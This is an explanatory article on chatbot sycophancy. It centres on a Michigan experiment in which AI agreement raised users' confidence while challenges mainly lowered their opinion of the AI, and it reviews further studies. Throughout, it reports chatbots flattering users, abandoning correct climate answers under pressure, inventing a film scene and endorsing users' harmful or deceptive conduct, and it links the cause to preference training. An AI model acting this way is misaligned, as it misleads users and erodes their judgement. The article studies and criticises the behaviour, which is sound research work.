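# The University of Michigan study of how people respond when a chatbot agrees or disagrees with them

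## Why chatbots tend to agree with their users

In September 2026, psychologists at the University of Michigan reported that 482 US adults who had made a choice in an interpersonal dilemma grew more confident in that choice when an AI response agreed with their reasoning. When the response challenged them, their confidence did not fall significantly, but they thought less of the AI.

How much this matters outside a laboratory depends on whether chatbots usually agree or disagree with people, and they tend to agree. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that write by predicting what text should come next. Researchers use the term sycophancy for a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user more than the facts or an impartial judge would support. A chatbot is not being sycophantic when it correctly tells people they are right,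 or when it corrects itself after a user points out a real mistake. Because a friendly reply alone doesn't show sycophancy, a researcher has to compare it with a known fact, with what an unbiased person would say, or with what the same chatbot tells somebody with the opposite view.

### What counts as sycophancy

The simplest form of this tendency is agreeing with a user's opinion. The Nerve reports that the campaign group Global Witness tested for it by inventing two users. "Harry Smith" began his conversations by saying that he disliked scientists, doubted that Covid-19 was real and thought vaccines were dangerous. "April Peters" said the opposite. The investigators found that chatbots responded with climate denial to users who voiced doubts about vaccines and Covid. Since the facts about the climate are the same for both users, the difference in the answers suggests that the users' stated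 views caused it.

A chatbot can also drop a correct answer under pressure. Most chatbots correctly say that the film *Good Will Hunting* has no scene that refers to Adolf Hitler. But when users nudge them, many agree that it does and make up the scene, according to *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie*, the Rochester Institute of Technology's account of a test its researchers led. This form of agreement is the easiest to measure because the correct answer is known.

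The form closest to the Michigan experiment is validating a person's conduct in a personal conflict. People have brought such conflicts to chatbots for almost as long as chatbots have been public. The Star's *Seeking a sounding board?* (2026) lists help with breakup texts, parenting advice and rulings on who was right in a fight, and notes that chatbots appeal to people partly because they seem objective. That impression makes the problem worse, because people who think a reply is neutral have reason to treat agreement as evidence that they were right. There is no established correct answer to who should apologise to whom, so researchers have to compare chatbots' replies with human judgement. By that measure, chatbots side with the user too often. Computer scientists at Stanford found that models affirmed users' behaviour even when it was harmful or illegal, according to Stanford University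 (2026). Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports that the models were 49 percent more likely than a human to affirm the user's point of view.

Different kinds of agreement with users do not necessarily rise and fall together. A developer could train a model to keep its answer about carbon dioxide when a user objects, and the model could still tell every user who describes an argument with their sister that the sister was being unreasonable.

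### How training produces it

Some agreement probably arises before anyone rates a chatbot's replies, because the user's framing affects what the model writes. Oleg Urminsky, who studies how people search for information, explains in Chicago Booth Review's *Should AI Disagree with You?* (2026) that a language model predicts what text would fit the conversation, rather than judging whether opening a tea shop is a good idea. If online writing that starts from a hopeful question tends to stay hopeful, the model's reply will too. When a user asks the same model for five reasons why a tea shop would use up their retirement savings, it draws on quite different material.

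The larger push comes from a later stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In outline:

1. The model writes two or more answers to the same message, and people pick the one they prefer.
2. The developer fits a second program, the reward model, to those choices. It gives every answer a score, so that answers people tend to pick score higher.
3. The developer adjusts the chatbot so that it writes high-scoring answers more often, usually with a penalty for straying too far from how it wrote before.

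Training can make a chatbot agreeable even if no rater wants flattery, as long as the answer that takes the user's side wins somewhat more often when two answers are about equally good. In the standard mathematics of the method, the chance that answer A beats answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the scores the reward model gives them. Suppose, for illustration, that the agreeable answer wins 60 percent of the time. The gap in scores is then the logarithm of 60/40, about 0.41. Training multiplies the chatbot's odds of agreeing by e^(0.41/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for straying from its original behavior, so a weak penalty can greatly amplify the raters' mild preference. If the chatbot used to agree half the time, it ends up agreeing 60 percent of the time with β at 1, matching the raters' preference, and about 98 percent of the time with β at 0.1.

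Real training is more complicated than this, and researchers have not settled how much each part contributes. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cites earlier work in which some kinds of sycophancy grew stronger after preference training, but notes that it is often unclear whether the learned scores, the optimisation or both are responsible. The paper traces how biased comparisons produce a biased reward, which in turn affects the chatbot's behaviour. It also proposes preventing preference training from increasing agreement with the user's stance, while otherwise keeping the model as close as possible to the one ordinary training would have produced.

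In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, days after releasing it because the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In its analysis that May, the company partly blamed a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, a Korean essay on why people choose agreeable AI, cites this analysis and a 2023 Anthropic study as evidence that rewarding the answers people like produces chatbots that agree with them.

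A written rule against sycophancy was not enough to stop it. OpenAI had included one in the February 2025 version of its Model Spec, its published account of how its models should behave, two months before the failed update. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic similarly asks the model to point out things people may not want to hear. Instructions given at the time of use can help, at least in simulation. Lee reports a Georgia Tech result in which telling a chatbot not to simply agree reduced replies that went along with delusions by 73.8 percent.

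Developers also have a commercial reason to leave some of the agreement in, because it keeps people coming back even though it does harm. The Stanford team found that people preferred the AI that affirmed them, and Michigan Public's *Sycophantic AI flatters and suggests you are not to blame* (2026) quotes the paper's description of this result as "perverse incentives".

### How common it is

The largest recent test of whether chatbots keep to correct answers under pressure comes from UNESCO and University College London, which presented it at the COP31 climate conference on 16 November 2026. The project covered up to 33 models, and the best of them answered 88 to 96 percent of textbook-style climate questions correctly. Researchers challenged correct answers from 15 models, first with plain disagreement, then with a claim to expertise, and finally with fabricated evidence. Every model gave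 up some correct answers, according to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), which carries the United Nations' news report. Das (2026), in *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back*, reports that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points under sustained pressure.

Roughly eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first, plain disagreement, before the researchers had claimed any credentials or invented any data. If the lost accuracy divides in the same way, then a user who typed nothing more than "I don't think that's right" would have cost the models something like 25 to 28 points. (The eight in ten refers to answers that changed. It does not mean that models reverse themselves 80 percent of the time anyone objects, though some of the lead author's remarks to the press could be heard that way.)

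Accounts differ on how many of the models endorsed false claims. Heath (2026), in *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information*, writes that after repeated prompting every model confirmed false statements, including that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change. According to the United Nations report, every model gave way, but only some endorsed claims like that one. The second account is the safer reading, and a chatbot that becomes vague is meaningfully different from one that asserts a falsehood.

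More importantly, UNESCO published no results by model for this experiment, and its report names only two of the 15 models. Illingworth (2026), in *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist*, therefore ran a small version on three popular chatbots, using three false climate claims and the same kinds of pressure. In 27 conversations, none of the three changed its answer at the first objection. Claude and Gemini opened every reply by restating that the claim was false. The free version of ChatGPT stopped calling the claim false in five of its nine conversations, four of them after the user claimed to be a climate scientist. One person's 27 conversations can't overturn a test of 15 models, but they suggest that the UNESCO average hides large differences between models, and that some widely used chatbots resist pressure much better than the average implies.

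A University of Arizona study published in *Scientific Reports* in 2026 gives far lower numbers. Jordan Rodriguez, Marvin Slepian and their colleagues wrote 100 false statements, such as "Cheese is green" and "All fungi are plants", and repeated each one 50 times in a single conversation with each of seven models. Hedrih (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* that GPT-3.5 affirmed the false statement in 12.3 percent of its 5,000 responses and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 0.08 percent (four responses). The rate was 3.1 percent for Gemini 1.5 Pro and below 1.5 percent for the other four models. These figures slightly overstate how often the models agreed, because annotators also counted a reply as an affirmation if it rejected the statement but made another serious error.

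GPT-3.5 agreed more often as the prompts were repeated, affirming 3 of the 100 statements on the first prompt and 18 by the fiftieth. Some models alternated between accepting and rejecting the same statement, so what a user ended up believing could depend on when they stopped typing. When the researchers later showed models their own mistaken replies in a fresh conversation, four of the seven corrected every one, according to Kelley in *Study*, the university's announcement. Those models could evidently still produce the right answer, but the pressure of the earlier conversation had led them to give a wrong one.

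The two tests applied different kinds of pressure, so their results are not directly comparable. Repeating that cheese is green is weak pressure because the claim is absurd and comes with no argument. The UNESCO researchers disputed answers on a technical subject, citing credentials and invented evidence. The Arizona models are also old by now, especially GPT-3.5, so the 12.3 percent figure is a poor guide to the models people use today. Models also differed in the Rochester test, which used films and novels. Claude resisted best, followed fairly closely by Grok and ChatGPT, with Gemini and DeepSeek further back. According to Stuff (2026), nobody yet knows why some systems resist better than others.

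All of these tests concern facts. An October 2026 experiment by the psychologists Hall and Hart, which Lee describes, offers a clue about personal matters. They had 438 people discuss a relationship problem with a chatbot that validated them, one that challenged them, or a baseline chatbot with no instruction to do either. The baseline and validating chatbots had about the same effect on how much people liked the chatbot, enjoyed the conversation and engaged with the problem.

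### How researchers measure its influence on people

Showing how a chatbot's agreement affects people takes a different kind of study from showing that chatbots agree too much. Researchers randomly assign participants to read either an agreeing response, which supports the choice or reasoning the person has already stated, or a challenging response, which argues against it. With enough participants, the two groups should be alike in everything else. Comparing people who use agreeable chatbots with people who don't wouldn't isolate the effect of agreement, because those groups may have differed from the start.

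Most such studies also ask for ratings before and after the response. Suppose a woman rates her confidence in a decision at 70 out of 100, reads a response that agrees with her, and then rates it at 76. The response may not have caused the whole six-point rise, because people can grow surer of a choice just by thinking about it again or rating it twice. A control group does the same task without any AI response. If its ratings rise by four points on average, only two of the six points can be attributed to the AI.

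Comparing people who read agreement with people who read a challenge can't show whether one affects confidence more than the other. Suppose the first group finishes ten points more confident. Agreement may have added ten points, the challenge may have removed ten, or each may have shifted confidence by five. Confidence ratings taken beforehand help distinguish these possibilities, and a control group helps more.

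A difference is statistically significant when chance alone would rarely produce one that large. A drop that is "not significant" may be due only to chance, or it may be real but too small to detect with that number of participants.

People can report more or less confidence in a choice without changing their opinion. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), an experiment with 304 people, separates changes in confidence from changes in opinion by sorting participants into five groups. Some switch to the opposite position. Some keep their position and become more certain after the AI agrees (reinforcement), while others keep it but become less certain after the AI disagrees (weakening). Others don't change, and a few move away from whatever the AI argued. By this classification, the Michigan study found reinforcement but no clear matching weakening, a result it would have missed if it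 had recorded only whether people switched sides.

Studies also differ in whether people can reply. In some, people read a fixed text. In others, they have a live conversation, as in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), which measured belief before and after a chat. A live chatbot can respond to a person's specific reason for not being persuaded, so a challenge that fails as a fixed text might still succeed in conversation.

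## The Michigan experiment and how far its result can be read

An obvious remedy for sycophancy is to train chatbots to disagree with their users more often. This only works if people reconsider when a chatbot disagrees. In the Michigan study, co-lead authors Atakan Atamer and Olivia Pinto tested whether people do, and they published the results with their colleagues in *Computers in Human Behavior Reports*.

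### What participants did

Each of the 482 participants considered one of three hypothetical dilemmas, according to Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?* (2026), which reprints the university's press release. One dilemma was a conflict between a partner and family, another was whether to forgive a partner who had cheated, and the third was whether to voice a preference that a group of friends did not share. None had an objectively right or wrong answer.

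The procedure then went as follows:

1. Participants made a choice and rated how strongly they believed in it.
2. They received an AI response that either agreed with their reasoning or challenged it.
3. They rated their confidence in the choice and gave their impressions of the AI: how well it could understand emotions, how human it seemed, and whether they would use AI again for a similar conversation.

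In this survey experiment, the researchers varied what the AI response argued and measured the effects entirely through participants' answers to rating questions. The format lets hundreds of people face the same situation, which would be impossible with their own breakups and family arguments. But it doesn't record what participants do afterward, and a woman who answers that she wouldn't ask a chatbot about her relationship again may do so that same evening.

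The release gives no average ratings, effect sizes, confidence intervals or group sizes, and no separate results for the three dilemmas. It also doesn't specify how the researchers assigned people to the two kinds of response, who or what wrote the responses, whether participants could reply, or whether there was a no-AI control group. Because the release describes one response per person and only two kinds of response, every participant probably read a response and couldn't reply to it, but this is an inference.

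Who wrote the responses affects what "disagreement" meant in the experiment. The AI supposedly challenged participants' reasoning, but the release mentions only a choice and a rating that they gave beforehand. If they also typed out their reasons and a chatbot replied to those, the challenge could address what each person cared about. Otherwise, everyone who chose to forgive the cheating partner may have read the same general case for leaving. People can dismiss a general argument more easily, so a failure to lower their confidence would tell us less about real chatbots, which respond to what the user has written.

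### What the researchers found

The researchers found that people's confidence rose after the AI agreed with them but did not fall significantly after it challenged them. Those who read a challenge were more likely to see the AI as "machine-like", thought it less capable of understanding human emotions, and were less interested in using AI for similar conversations.

Atamer suggests that people who encounter disagreement "may simply discount the AI's response". The researchers argue that AI systems that consistently agree with users can make them more confident without improving their reasoning, and that making the systems disagree more may not be enough to solve the problem.

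The first part of this argument has better evidence. The researchers detected a rise in confidence, which fits with the Stanford experiments on personal conflicts. Stanford University reports that users of an agreeable AI in those experiments became more convinced that they were right. The part about disagreement depends on the researchers not finding an effect they looked for, which is much harder to interpret.

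The result is also a weaker argument against disagreement than it may seem, because a chatbot that challenges users at least avoids making them more confident. If agreement added 0.3 points to users' confidence on a seven-point scale and a challenge left their confidence unchanged, replacing half of a chatbot's agreeing responses with challenging ones would halve the total boost. The drop in people's interest in using AI again is probably the more serious problem for developers, because users who dislike a challenge can move to a chatbot that flatters them.

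That drop comes from comparing the two groups with each other, whereas the confidence result comes from measuring each group before and after the AI response. People could rate the AI only after reading what it wrote, and those who read a challenge thought less of it than those who read agreement. Disagreement may have lowered opinions of the AI, but agreement may equally have raised them. RedUSERS's *La IA se equivoca, salvo cuando nos da la razón* (2026), a Spanish-language news report on the study, describes the second possibility, with people more willing to work with AI after it had agreed with them. Ratings from people who had read a neutral response would help show which happened.

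Tone may also have affected the ratings. A response that supports someone's decision to forgive a partner will naturally contain some sympathy, while one that argues against the decision may go straight to the objections. If the responses differed in this way, participants may have called the challenging one machine-like because it was cold rather than because it disagreed. An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving some people a warm challenge and others a blunt one with the same arguments. If the warm version earned good ratings, developers would have an easier task than the Michigan result suggests.

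### Whether people ignored the disagreement

Participants who read a challenge did not clearly become less confident, but they evidently read the response and reacted to it, since they gave the AI worse ratings for emotional understanding, human likeness and future use. It would therefore be inaccurate to say that people listen to AI when it agrees with them and ignore it when it doesn't.

Some press coverage errs in other directions. In the line that introduces Gadget's reprint, people "turn against chatbots that disagree with them on social issues". This acknowledges that people reacted, but "turn against" is a strong phrase for lower ratings on a few questions, and "social issues" suggests politics, when the dilemmas were about partners, family and friends.

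The headline in RedUSERS translates as "AI is wrong, except when it agrees with us", though the release mentions no question about whether the AI was right. The article also says that confidence "no disminuía" (did not fall), omitting the important qualifier "significantly". It says participants resolved a series of dilemmas and then answered a question about how the AI had affected their confidence. According to the release, each person considered one dilemma, and the researchers measured confidence itself. Measuring confidence is the better method because people asked how a message affected them give their own theory of its influence, while ratings before and after can pick up a change they haven't noticed.

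Two other recent experiments suggest that people can take a challenge seriously without giving in to it. In *What's the Difference?* (2026), 81 people chose a medical diagnosis, received a recommendation from an AI symptom checker with a voice, and could then change their choice. They took markedly longer to decide when the recommendation contradicted them. The delay suggests that they didn't simply ignore the advice, though they may have spent the extra time looking for reasons to reject it rather than weighing it fairly.

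*Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) describes a 440-person experiment on how people respond when a computer's recommendation conflicts with their own judgement. Advice that participants believed came from AI was linked to lower confidence, and the decline was larger among those who rejected it. This is nearly the opposite of the simple reading of the Michigan study, because people who turned the advice down still felt less sure of themselves. Participants chose whether to accept the advice, so those who accepted it and those who rejected it may have differed in other ways. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that a challenge from an AI generally has no effect on people's confidence.

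Atamer's word "discount" is better than "ignore" because it allows for people who consider a response and then give it little weight. But the study does not establish that participants did this. They may have kept their confidence because they thought less of the AI, which would be source discounting. They may instead have found the argument weak and disliked the AI for separate reasons, or rejected the argument first and marked the AI down afterwards. The ratings would show the same pattern in all three cases. To test for source discounting, researchers would have to change people's opinion of the AI before it disagreed with them, for instance by telling some participants that it had given excellent advice in the past.

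### How large a fall the study could have missed

A fall that is not statistically significant can still be real, so how much the Michigan result tells us depends on the smallest real fall that a study of this size could detect. We can estimate that without the paper's own figures.

Suppose that the researchers split the 482 participants evenly, so that about 241 read a challenge, and that they tested whether the average change in confidence differed from zero. Researchers usually set the threshold for significance at 5 percent and aim for 80 percent power, meaning that if the effect is real, four out of five such studies would detect it. Under these conventions, the smallest average change that a study can reliably detect is

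(1.96 + 0.84) / √n

where n is the number of people in the group. The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent test and the 0.84 from the 80 percent power. The answer is in standard deviations of the change, a measure of how much people vary in how far their ratings move. With 241 people it is 2.80 / 15.5, or about 0.18. If the changes had a standard deviation of one point on a seven-point scale, the study could therefore reliably detect an average fall of 0.18 points.

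The study is much less sensitive for any single dilemma. Three dilemmas and two kinds of response make six groups of about 80 people, and for a group of 80 the smallest reliably detectable change is about 0.31 standard deviations. The chance of detecting a real fall drops quickly below these thresholds:

| Real average fall, in standard deviations | Chance of detecting it with 241 people | Chance of detecting it with 80 people |
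| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 12% | 7% |
| 0.10 | 34% | 14% |
| 0.18 | 80% | 36% |
| 0.31 | over 99% | 79% |

If a single challenge usually reduced people's confidence a lot, a group of 241 would almost certainly have been large enough to detect it. But if challenges typically reduce confidence by 0.1 standard deviations, half of what psychologists conventionally call a small effect, about two out of three studies of this size would fail to find a statistically significant decrease.

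By the same arithmetic, an average fall in a group of 241 becomes significant at about 0.13 standard deviations, so any fall the researchers observed was presumably smaller than that. The 95 percent confidence interval, the range of real values reasonably compatible with the data, extends about 0.13 on either side of the observed value. "No significant decrease" could therefore describe an observed change of exactly zero, in which case the real change could plausibly be anything from a fall of 0.13 to a rise of 0.13. It could also describe an observed fall that only just missed significance, in which case the real fall could be as large as 0.25.

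Researchers who want to claim that something did not change have to show that any change was too small to matter. *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions*, for example, reports an experiment in which 52 people had friendly conversations with an AI on five consecutive days and also completed a control condition in which they kept a journal. Their average trust in chatbots was 3.30 after the conversations and 3.25 after the journaling. The researchers reported a confidence interval of −0.11 to 0.21 points for the difference. They also calculated a Bayes factor of 0.18, which means the data were about five and a half times more likely if the conversations had no effect on trust than if they had one.

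Even this evidence does not quite justify the paper's statement that trust "remained unchanged". The top of the interval, 0.21 points, is nearly a third of the standard deviation of the trust ratings, and a Bayes factor depends on the effect size the researchers assume under the alternative hypothesis. But the interval shows how much change is consistent with the data, so readers can judge whether it matters. A claim that challenges from an AI leave confidence unchanged would need the same kind of evidence.

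### Comparing the rise with the fall

The Michigan result does not show that agreement affects people more than disagreement does. The study found a significant rise in one group and a non-significant fall in the other, but neither test compares the two effects.

Suppose, for example, that confidence rises by 0.30 points after agreement and falls by 0.15 after a challenge, and that each estimate has a standard error of 0.10. The standard error measures how much an estimate would vary if researchers repeated the study with new participants. Dividing each change by its standard error gives a z-score, and a z-score beyond 1.96 is significant at the 5 percent level. The rise is clearly significant, with a z-score of 3.0, but the fall is not, with a z-score of 1.5. A press release could accurately report that agreement raised confidence and that disagreement did not significantly lower it.

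The rise is 0.15 points larger than the fall. Each estimate has a standard error of 0.10, so the standard error of the difference is √(0.10² + 0.10²), or about 0.14, and the z-score is about 1.1. If agreement and disagreement had equally strong effects, chance would still produce a gap at least this large nearly 30 percent of the time. The real rise could plausibly be as small as 0.10 and the real fall as large as 0.35, which would make disagreement the stronger influence.

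With 100 people per group, the standard error would be 0.10 if their changes had a standard deviation of one point. A researcher would need about 700 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of 0.15 between the sizes of the two effects. A study can therefore be large enough to show that agreement matters but far too small to show that it matters more than disagreement.

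This comparison differs from a simpler one between the two groups. In the invented example, the agreement group's change from its starting point is 0.45 points higher than the challenge group's, with a z-score of about 3.2. That would show only that what the AI argues makes a difference. *What's the Difference?* provides a real estimate of this kind. The change in confidence was 1.01 scale points more positive after the AI confirmed a diagnosis than after it contradicted one, with a 95 percent interval from 0.87 to 1.15. The interval is far from zero, so the AI's position clearly mattered in that experiment, but we can't tell from this figure how much of the gap came from people gaining confidence and how much from people losing it.

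In the diagnosis experiment, people could switch diagnoses between the two confidence ratings, and comparing the ratings of someone who switched makes little sense because they are about different diagnoses. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only the 76.5 percent of trials in which people kept their first choice, and the difference was about the same, at 1.08 points. In the Michigan study, a participant who came to doubt the decision to forgive a partner might also have wanted to switch, but the release doesn't describe any chance to do so. If participants could only rate their original choice, a lower rating could mean either that they were less sure of it or that they had abandoned it.

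Answering twice could also create a false imbalance. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that thinking about a dilemma again raises confidence by 0.15 points, agreement adds another 0.15, and a challenge takes 0.15 away. The group that read agreement would end up 0.30 points more confident, and the group that read a challenge would not change. These results would look just like the Michigan ones even though the AI's two effects were equal in size. If thinking again instead made people less sure, the true effect of agreement would be larger than it looked and the effect of a challenge smaller. A no-AI control group would show which was happening.

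The rating scale can also distort the comparison. A participant who starts at the top of the scale can't report more confidence after the AI agrees. This ceiling would make the effect of agreement look smaller than it is, so it can't explain the rise the researchers found. It might help explain why they didn't find a fall, because someone who is far more certain than the top rating requires can lose some certainty and still choose that rating. How much this matters depends on how many people started near the top.

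Finally, an average can hide changes in opposite directions. If 40 of the 241 people who read a challenge lost one point of confidence, 28 gained one point and the other 173 stayed the same, the average fall would be 0.05 points, with a z-score of about 1.5, which is not significant. Yet one participant in six would have become less confident. Whether a developer should care about the average or about the one in six depends on who those people are. If they had the most reason to doubt their choice, the challenge had the right effect on them.

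### From an imagined dilemma to a real one

Participants were responding to somebody else's problem. A person who imagines a cheating partner has no shared home or children to consider, and loses nothing by choosing badly. This could make their confidence easier to change than in real life, because they have little invested in their answer, or harder, because they have little reason to think carefully about an objection. The three dilemmas also differ in seriousness. Disagreeing with friends about a preference is much less serious than deciding whether to leave a partner, and a combined result could hide a different reaction to each.

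In real life, the user also describes the situation. Someone who asks a chatbot about a fight with their sister leaves things out and knows much more than the chatbot does, so they have a ready reason to dismiss a challenge ("it doesn't know what she's like") that a participant reading a standard scenario doesn't have. On the other hand, a chatbot that knows the details of a user's situation can make a more specific objection.

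The participants had also made a choice and rated it before the AI gave its view. Many people consult a chatbot while they are still undecided, when a warning may influence them more. But people can still change their minds after choosing. In *What's the Difference?*, the odds that people changed their diagnosis were about 230 times higher after the AI contradicted them than after it confirmed their choice. If, for illustration, only one person in 200 switched after confirmation, slightly more than half would have switched after contradiction. That experiment concerned medical questions, where people may expect an AI to know something they don't. They have less reason to expect this when deciding whether to forgive someone.

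The format of the exchange may also matter. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes a series of experiments in which an AI tried to change people's minds in conversation, presenting itself to some as a person and to others as an AI. Participants argued back less when they thought they were talking to an AI. They used fewer words such as "but" and "however" and gave fewer reasons for their own position, apparently because they thought the AI couldn't be persuaded. The AI was more persuasive when people knew it was an AI, because arguing leads people to produce reasons for what they already believe, which makes them harder to persuade.

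This advantage shrank when the researchers told participants that the AI could be persuaded, or gave them the goal of persuading it. It disappeared when participants received a one-way message they couldn't answer. If the Michigan participants also read a one-way message, the study tested AI disagreement in a format where AI has no persuasive advantage over humans. Tomaino's result compares AI with humans, so it doesn't imply that one-way messages fail to persuade people. But it is a good reason not to assume that a live chatbot making the same case would have had the same effect.

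A single exchange also can't show what happens as people get used to a chatbot. In *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions*, the five days of friendly conversation made no detectable difference to trust, but they did change how empathetic people thought the technology was. The average rating was 67.8 after the conversations and 51.6 after the journaling. The Michigan participants rated emotional understanding, among other qualities, lower after a challenge. Someone who has found a chatbot understanding for weeks might forgive a single disagreement, take it more seriously, or feel betrayed by it.

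The dilemmas had no correct answer, which limits the result in another way. When there are reasonable arguments on both sides, nobody can say how much less confident a person should be after reading one more argument, so someone who stays just as confident isn't necessarily stubborn. The agreeing responses weren't necessarily sycophantic either, because an impartial judge might have supported the same choice. The study measured the effect of agreement in general, which may differ from the effect of undeserved agreement.

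The researchers also warn that chatbots can reinforce harmful ideas and distorted perceptions of reality, according to Gadget. In those cases, a chatbot that disagrees can point to facts, which it couldn't do when telling someone not to forgive an imaginary partner. People with distorted beliefs may also be much harder to persuade than the average survey participant. The Michigan experiment doesn't show which of these differences would matter more.

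## Experiments on personal conflicts and moral dilemmas

The Michigan study measured how sure people felt of a choice, but not how they then meant to treat the other person, who bears much of the harm when a chatbot wrongly takes the user's side. The Stanford experiments on personal conflicts measured those intentions. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published them in *Science* in March as *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. A preprint with the same title, posted the previous October, included two of the three experiments (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025).

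### How often chatbots take the user's side

The researchers first gave 11 models three sets of text:

- 3,027 requests for personal advice, which people on Reddit or professional columnists had already answered.
- 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and others judge who was at fault. In every post the researchers chose, the forum had blamed the poster.
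- 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

They then counted how often the replies endorsed what the user had done or proposed to do. On the advice requests, humans endorsed it 39 percent of the time and the models "48% more". On the Reddit posts the models sided with the poster in 51 percent of cases, and they endorsed 47 percent of the harmful acts. (The preprint has 47 percent for the advice requests and an overall figure of 50 percent, where the published paper has 49.)

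The much-quoted finding that the models endorsed users 49 percent more often than humans did almost certainly refers to percentage points. According to Stanford University, the figure combines the advice requests with the Reddit posts, and the human rate on the Reddit posts was zero, so a relative increase can't be calculated for them. On the advice requests, then, the models endorsed the user about 87 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for humans, a much larger gap than most readers would infer from "49 percent more".

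These rates leave out every reply that took no explicit position, and a typical model took one in only about 885 of its 3,027 advice replies. The preprint reports the same pattern under other ways of counting, which makes this less of a concern. On the Reddit posts, the models had to answer with a bare verdict, so a model that guessed at random would have sided with the poster half the time. The 51 percent shows that models often disagreed with the forum, but the advice requests are better evidence that they lean towards the user. The rates are also out of date, because the researchers ran these tests between March and August 2025, on models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7.

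The endorsements rarely sounded like flattery. Stanford University gives the example of a user who had deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model called this "unconventional" and credited the user with "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics" of the relationship.

### Imagined and real conflicts

In two of the experiments, participants imagined being the poster in one of four Reddit disputes. The forum had blamed the poster in all four, but GPT-4o had not. Each participant read a reply that either affirmed or condemned the poster's behaviour. They then wrote a message to the other person in the dispute, and rated from 1 to 7 how much they had been in the right and how willing they were to apologise, repair the situation or change something about themselves.

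In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives in eight rounds of live chat. The researchers instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. More than half of the people they recruited did not reach the chat because they couldn't recall a conflict very similar to any of four examples.

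People who received affirmation differed from those who received disapproval by the following number of points. Percentages are relative to the disapproval group's average.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imagined conflict, tone varied | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Imagined conflict, source label varied | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
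| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

These results cover only what participants intended to do, but the messages they wrote showed the same pattern. About 75 percent of those who had read disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had read affirmation.

When participants discussed a real conflict in a live chat, the effects were about a third to two-thirds as large as in the imagined disputes. One likely reason is that participants in the imagined disputes had no stake in the poster's behaviour and hadn't said what they thought of it, so the *disapproving* reply would have agreed with anyone who privately thought the poster had behaved badly. The live chat is much closer to how people use chatbots, so its results are the better guide to ordinary use.

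Participants also preferred the AI that affirmed them. In the live chat, they rated its replies about half a point higher in quality and were 13 percent more willing to use it again for similar questions. They trusted its competence 8 percent more and its integrity 9 percent more. Yet according to Stanford University, participants rated the two kinds of AI as equally objective. In the experiment that varied the source label, affirmation had a stronger effect on people who thought their adviser was objective.

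### Tone, labels and warnings

Cheng and colleagues tested whether a reply's tone affects how people respond to it, since developers could change the tone without changing the content. They wrote each reply to the first set of imagined conflicts in two styles, one warm and informal like a close friend's and the other neutral and machine-like. Tone had no detectable effect on how strongly people felt they were in the right or on their willingness to repair the relationship.

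Michigan's participants did, however, call the challenging AI machine-like, possibly because its challenges were colder than the agreeing responses. In the Stanford experiment, affirmation raised trust in the AI's integrity by 0.61 points, and warmth reduced that advantage by 0.57. If the 0.61 describes the machine-like replies, as seems likely, participants trusted the integrity of a warm AI almost as much when it disapproved as when it affirmed. The interval around the 0.57 runs from about zero to 1.14, so this is only a hint, but an encouraging one for anyone who wants a chatbot to disagree without driving users away.

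The researchers told half of the 801 people in the second experiment that a person had written the reply and the other half that an AI had, though an AI wrote all the replies. People who believed the AI label rated the adviser's integrity 1.09 points lower and were less willing to return to it. But the label made no significant difference to how much the reply influenced them.

A blunter approach is to warn users that the chatbot flatters them. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a sycophantic chatbot, with one of three banners or no banner. A banner that only identified the chatbot as AI had no detectable effect on any measured outcome. The two stronger banners warned that the chatbot might validate users even when they were wrong, and one added that this harms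 relationships and well-being. Both lowered trust in the AI's integrity, by 0.18 and 0.16 standard deviations, but neither significantly reduced people's sense of being in the right or increased their willingness to repair the relationship.

The paper's title slightly overstates the results. Under the two stronger warnings, people's sense of being in the right fell by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, with confidence intervals extending to falls of 0.19 and 0.20. The researchers had decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 would be large enough to matter, and these results don't rule one out. The title is better supported for willingness to repair the relationship, where the strongest warning made almost no difference and the interval excludes any improvement above 0.09.

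### Whether affirmation or disapproval made the difference

After the live chat, people who received affirmation were about a point more convinced that they were in the right than people who received disapproval. This doesn't show whether affirmation raised conviction or disapproval lowered it, because the researchers took ratings only after the conversation and had neither a neutral AI nor a group without an AI. Conlon and Schwardmann did include a group without an AI in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026). Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral AI, and explain that participants often took "neutral" replies as implicit approval.

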